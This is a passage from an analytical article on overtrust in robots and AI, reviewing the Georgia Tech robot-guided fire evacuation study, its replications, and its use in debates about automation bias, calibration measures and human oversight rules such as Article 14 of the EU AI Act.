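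Ullrich and colleagues treat the decision to use a system as only a proxy for trust, and acknowledge that other factors affect that decision. Their caution reflects a wider disagreement about terms. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues report on a 2020 workshop of 25 people from robotics, law, philosophy and other fields. They write that "conceptual clarity and a shared framework for approaching overtrust are missing". The participants struggled to define overtrust, and one called it "a very strange concept" because it puts trust on a scale that runs past the desirable level. They did agree that it involves expecting more from a system than it can deliver.

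| Source | What counts as overtrust | Does it fit the main fire study? |
|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | Believing that a robot will not deceive people or put them at risk | Yes, for participants who thought nobody would program it to mislead them |
| Washburn and colleagues | Relying on a system improperly | Only if following it to a real exit was improper |
| Ullrich and colleagues | Using a system beyond its actual capabilities | Doubtful, since it pointed to a real exit |
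| Aroyo and colleagues | Expecting performance beyond a system's limits | Unclear, since its limits depended on the hidden operator |

### Replication

The closest in-person follow-up comes from Wagner's own laboratory, now at Pennsylvania State University. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning participants, while a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people and report that 95.28% followed the robot. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the calculation may have excluded six people.

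*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes in more detail one condition with 14 people aged 20 to 65. A robot led each person to a room and waited there while they read. After four minutes an alarm sounded, and the robot gestured towards the door and set off for the more distant of two clearly marked exits. Twelve of the 14 people followed it.

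This makes it less likely that the high rate in 2016 was a quirk of one building or one group of students. But the account of the 14-person condition describes no navigation errors before the alarm, so it does not test the most surprising part of the original result, that people followed a robot they had just seen fail.

No independent team appears to have published a direct in-person replication of that part by December 2026. In 2021, Wagner knew of only one evacuation experiment outside his own group's research that used a physical robot and human participants. According to his summary, the robot influenced about 12% of evacuees to follow it. This figure shows how much following rates can vary with the setting, but it is not a failed replication, because the study was about crowd movement.

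### How researchers cite the result

Later papers often state the finding more firmly than the evidence allows. In their virtual-reality paper, Wagner and colleagues write that earlier work "definitely demonstrated" a tendency to overtrust evacuation robots. They also say that people tend to follow a robot regardless of its previous mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the fall from 45% to 12% in the crowd simulation. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, a talk at the University of Notre Dame, Wagner (2024) still said that his group's work "demonstrates" overtrust, although the 2018 framework paper, which he co-wrote, had called it open to debate whether trust was involved at all.

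Outside the group, Ullrich and colleagues write that participants followed the robot even when they noticed it going in the wrong direction, but in the main study it pointed to a real exit. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, cite the 2016 paper for the risk that people "might blindly follow a malfunctioning robot into danger". They argue from this that robots in an evacuation should keep out of people's way instead of guiding them. Only the dark-room condition resembles their description, and two of its six participants went into the room. Zhou and colleagues warn that the participants in their own experiment, a virtual evacuation with 56 people, were mostly young adults from a university setting and that behaviour in a real emergency might differ, but they do not mention that similar limits apply to the fire study.

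In *PA-SaR*, a paper on search-and-rescue robots, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) word the finding better, writing that people "may follow a robot despite previously observing unreliable behavior". This describes what the Georgia Tech participants did without claiming to know what they believed. The paper gives no sample size at that point and does not mention that the emergency was staged.

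## Use in arguments about automation bias and human oversight of AI

Many plans for using AI safely depend on human oversight, an arrangement in which a person monitors the system and can correct, override or stop it. The fire study offers a way to attack those plans, in three steps:

1. People follow machines even after seeing them fail.
2. People who oversee AI are in much the same position as the people who followed the robot.
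3. So a human in the loop is a weak safeguard, unless that person's trust is calibrated to how reliable the system is.

Few authors set out all three steps. The 2018 ethics column came close when it moved from evacuees to drivers of partly automated cars. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), which is about people who act on an AI system's recommendations, cites both the column and the fire study.

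Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that information is enough for people to give informed consent to dealing with social robots, because people may be unable to resist a robot's influence even when they understand it. If so, warning overseers about automation bias would achieve little. One of their examples is the fire study, where they say a robot led people into "taking a wrong turn during an evacuation scenario". This is weak support, because the exit was usable and nobody had warned the participants about the robot's influence.

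Other authors reach a similar conclusion from older research on automation. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) draws on work going back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983) to explain why a human in the loop "does not rescue us". For example, if a medical AI system leaves out a finding, automation bias predicts that the clinician will not recover it independently. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue from the same tradition that developers of large language models should treat overreliance as a central problem, and they do so without using the fire study. Much of this older research is about people whose job is to supervise a machine, so the case against relying on overseers would be almost as strong without that study.

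### Evacuees and operators

The second step is the weakest, and the Georgia Tech team gave the main reason to doubt it. In their 2018 framework paper, Wagner and colleagues contrast their work with experiments by Desai and colleagues, in which people could interrupt an autonomous robot. Those operators trusted the robot less when it performed poorly. An evacuee in physical danger cannot take control of the robot and can only choose between its guidance and their own intuition. Wagner and colleagues believe the two perspectives on trust are "significantly different".

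How much this matters depends on what the overseer does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation. At level 4, the computer suggests one option and the person decides. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10, it acts without any input from the person. The guide robot was at level 4, and so is an AI system that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. The Patriot missile battery that would fire unless its crew intervened was nearer level 6.

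Researchers call following a machine's bad guidance an error of commission and failing to step in an error of omission. The fire study has no data on omission, so it is a better analogy for AI advisers than for automatic systems that people supervise.

Even a doctor with an AI adviser differs from the evacuees. She can look at the scan herself, ask a colleague and take more than a few seconds to decide, while the evacuees had no way to check where the back exit led. But in a real fire the evacuees would have been risking their own lives, a reason to be careful that a reviewer on the hundredth case of the day doesn't have.

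The robot's physical presence also seems to matter. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. In the team's own experiments, far fewer people followed the simulated robots than the real one. Most of the AI that people oversee is software on a screen, so the 100% figure is probably a poor guide to how often they will defer to it.

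### How to measure calibration

The third step depends on calibration, which a single choice to follow or refuse cannot measure, because it does not show how reliance changes with reliability. Suppose that three people each work with three machines for 100 trials per machine:

| Person | Follows a machine that is right 60% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
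| Defers to everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distrusts everything | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Adjusts to reliability | 30% | 70% | 98% |

These figures are invented to illustrate the problem. A researcher who watched each person make one choice with the best machine would probably see the first and third both follow it, and could tell them apart only if the reliability changed.

The third person need not follow each machine exactly as often as it is right. If she would get 80% of the answers right on her own and cannot tell good advice from bad, she should always follow the machine that is right 95% of the time and never follow the one that is right 60% of the time. If she can check individual answers, the better test is whether she accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones.

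The fire study compared participants whom the robot had earlier guided directly with those it had guided badly, and both groups relied on it equally. Although this looks like poor calibration, each participant made only one choice, nearly everything about the emergency favored the same choice, and the robot had no failure rate to which participants could match their reliance.

Ibrahim and colleagues review the usual measures of reliance on AI. The simplest is agreement, which is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, but this includes people who would have given that answer anyway. To avoid this problem, researchers can use "switch fraction", for which they record people's answers before the advice and count how often people change them to match. For numerical estimates, "weight of advice" is how far a person moves toward the AI's answer. Someone who estimates 100, hears 200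 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. To measure calibration, they suggest planting errors in the AI's output and plotting how often people rely on it against how often it is correct.

Conversations with language models are harder to score. An answer can be partly right, a user can accept its argument but reject its recommendation, and the AI's influence can build up over many turns. Proposed measures include how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final draft and how often the user checks a source.

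### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Experiments with AI advice show that automation bias is real but far from universal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools. Part of its evidence is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Participants let more of the wrong suggestions stand when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. People with a favourable attitude to AI also caught fewer errors than sceptics.

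This study is better evidence about oversight than the fire study because its participants checked a stream of outputs, as many overseers do. It also suggests that some people defer to a machine simply to avoid the work of correcting it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Each person saw ten aircraft for a few seconds each and used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether they were friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of the easier trials with AI advice (143 of 1,592), compared with 3.9% for the cadets (20 of 516).

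These percentages understate the risk, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public switched to its answer 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. Either way, most people did not change their answers to match the AI's mistakes, whereas all 26 participants in Robinette's emergency experiment followed the robot.

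Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The public also had more reason to take advice, since they scored only 52% in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets scored 77%. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but a five-question practice round is a crude measure of skill.

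Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested, while the public made almost no distinction. Trusting a better-tested adviser more is the right kind of response for calibration, but the cadets were responding to a label. Advice from the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate in the experiment, just as the sign on the guide robot was no evidence that it knew the building.

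Ziadeh and Knoche's 2025 review gives another reason not to generalise from students and online volunteers. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their real work. Three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. These add up to ten, so Ziadeh and Knoche seem to have counted one study twice. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts realistic tasks.

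Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants having no incentive to check. That is plausible, but experts also know more and may have spotted the errors for that reason. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on so few studies and on a count of positive and negative results instead of a comparison of effect sizes.

Expertise may help less when a system is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that language models' errors become harder to detect as their outputs become more convincing. The fire study is a poor model of this danger, both for people overseeing AI and for drivers who have grown used to a reliable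 car.

Evidence from everyday use is thinner. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database. They found that incidents involving overreliance had become more numerous as AI spread and had remained a sustained share of all incidents. Reports of harm cannot be used to calculate a rate of overreliance, though, because nobody files one when a user checks an answer and rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge a general lack of empirical evidence about overreliance on language models, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures.

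### The case that distrust is the larger problem

Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argues in *Robophobia* that most of this worry is misdirected. He says people routinely prefer worse human decisions to better machine ones, and that people die as a result. He cites studies in which patients chose a human doctor even after researchers told them the machine was more effective, and research by Megan Stevenson in which most judges ignored or overruled an algorithm's advice about whom to release before trial. In his view, people compare machines with perfection when they should compare them with the alternative.

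Woods accepts that automation bias exists and calls bias in favour of machines "no better than antirobot bias". He also agrees that a human in the loop can be a poor safeguard. For some tasks, he suggests, a machine alone may be safest, followed by a person alone, and then the two together. While others want to improve the overseer, he recommends considering bans on humans in some decisions, or on semi-autonomous systems altogether.

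Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 10 of the 50 errors but wrongly overrules 20 of the 950 correct decisions. This leaves 60 errors, 10 more than the AI system made alone. A study that measures only how often people accept bad advice would not count the 20 correct decisions the reviewer overruled.

The calculation wrongly treats all errors as equal. Woods discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of an American missile launch was false. A reviewer who makes many routine decisions worse might still be worth having for one such case. By contrast, Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

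Kahn and colleagues' data seem to provide little evidence about which bias is more common, although at first sight they strongly support Woods. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, about five and eleven times the rates for accepting wrong advice. But these figures seem to include people who already had the right answer. Following advice meant switching to it, and the totals are about as large as the number of all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice confirmed the person's first judgement. The advice was correct about half the time, so 45% would mean that around nine in ten correct suggestions produced no switch, often because the person had already chosen the right answer. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

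Much of Woods's other evidence is about whether people want to use a machine, and reluctance to use one is compatible with deferring to it later. A patient may prefer a human doctor, and the doctor may still approve the AI's reading of the scan without checking it, because the hospital has installed the system and there are forty more scans to read. Stevenson's judges are a better counterexample to such deference, since they had the tool available and mostly disregarded it.

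### Warnings, transparency and explanations

If overseers sometimes trust a machine too much and sometimes too little, a remedy has to make them rely on it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Having the machine signal its malfunctions, as Robinette and colleagues recommended in the fire study, would do this if it can detect its own errors. Ibrahim and colleagues want language models to express uncertainty for the same reason, but say that models cannot yet do so reliably.

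They also suggest adding friction, such as an extra click before a user accepts an output. Beck and colleagues found that requiring extra work to correct an error led people to leave errors alone, so a designer who wants more scrutiny should make it slower to accept an output than to reject one. Ziadeh and Knoche favour having people form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, which some of the studies they review associate with more accurate decisions.

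Evidence that transparency reduces overtrust is mixed. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a family's healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to side with the robot, and most often assumed that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. Many were likely to follow the robot's recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or third-party interference. Overtrust appeared whether the robot communicated with high or low transparency.

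Explanations can worsen overtrust by persuading people without informing them. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, using the simulated office with the crowd and a robot that had already taken its detour. The robot showed each of 240 participants one of four messages, with about 60 participants per message. The comparison group saw no message and came from the laboratory's earlier crowd experiment.

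| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| ... because I am a robot? | 25% |
| ... because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| ... because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

The third message is a "placebic" explanation, which has the form of a reason but adds no useful information. The idea comes from a 1978 study in which Ellen Langer and colleagues found that empty reasons made people more willing to comply with a request. Nayyar and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations increase following "even if these messages are uninformative". Their statistics do not establish this, because only the last two messages produced a significant increase over no message. In their conclusion, they leave the effect of uninformative messages to future work.

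The result for the last message, an unsupported claim to know the way, is more troubling. It nearly quadrupled the share of participants who followed the robot, even though they had just seen it take a bad route and its exit was no closer than the crowd's. A second experiment compared a short message like this with a long one that described the robot's training and camera. The long message persuaded no more people than the short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

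Wagner is now working on robots that would reduce trust when it is too high. The work is funded by a $500,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation that runs from June 2021 to May 2027, according to Penn State's *CAREER* project page. The project aims to find out what leads people to trust a robot too much, enable a robot to recognise when someone is doing so, and develop commands and explanations that improve calibration. Recognising overtrust is difficult because, as the fire study showed, the same behaviour can come from trust, confusion or a wish to please the researchers. The work on commands and explanations includes behaviours that let a robot "assert authority", which might get people out of a burning building faster but could just as easily increase overtrust when the robot is wrong.

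### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. This requirement applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

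These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

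Awareness is a modest requirement, and participants who had noticed the guide robot getting lost followed it anyway. But knowing that a machine has failed is different from knowing that one tends to defer to machines, and the fire study did not test whether warning people about that tendency would help. Berzuk and colleagues' argument gives some reason for pessimism, while the cadets' results are mildly encouraging about training.

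Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* goes further. Green argues that people are largely unable to do what such policies expect of them, and that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites Green's paper in its framework for effective oversight. An organisation could test its oversight with the planted errors that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend for research. It would mix known mistakes with correct outputs in the cases its reviewers see, and count how many of each they overrule.
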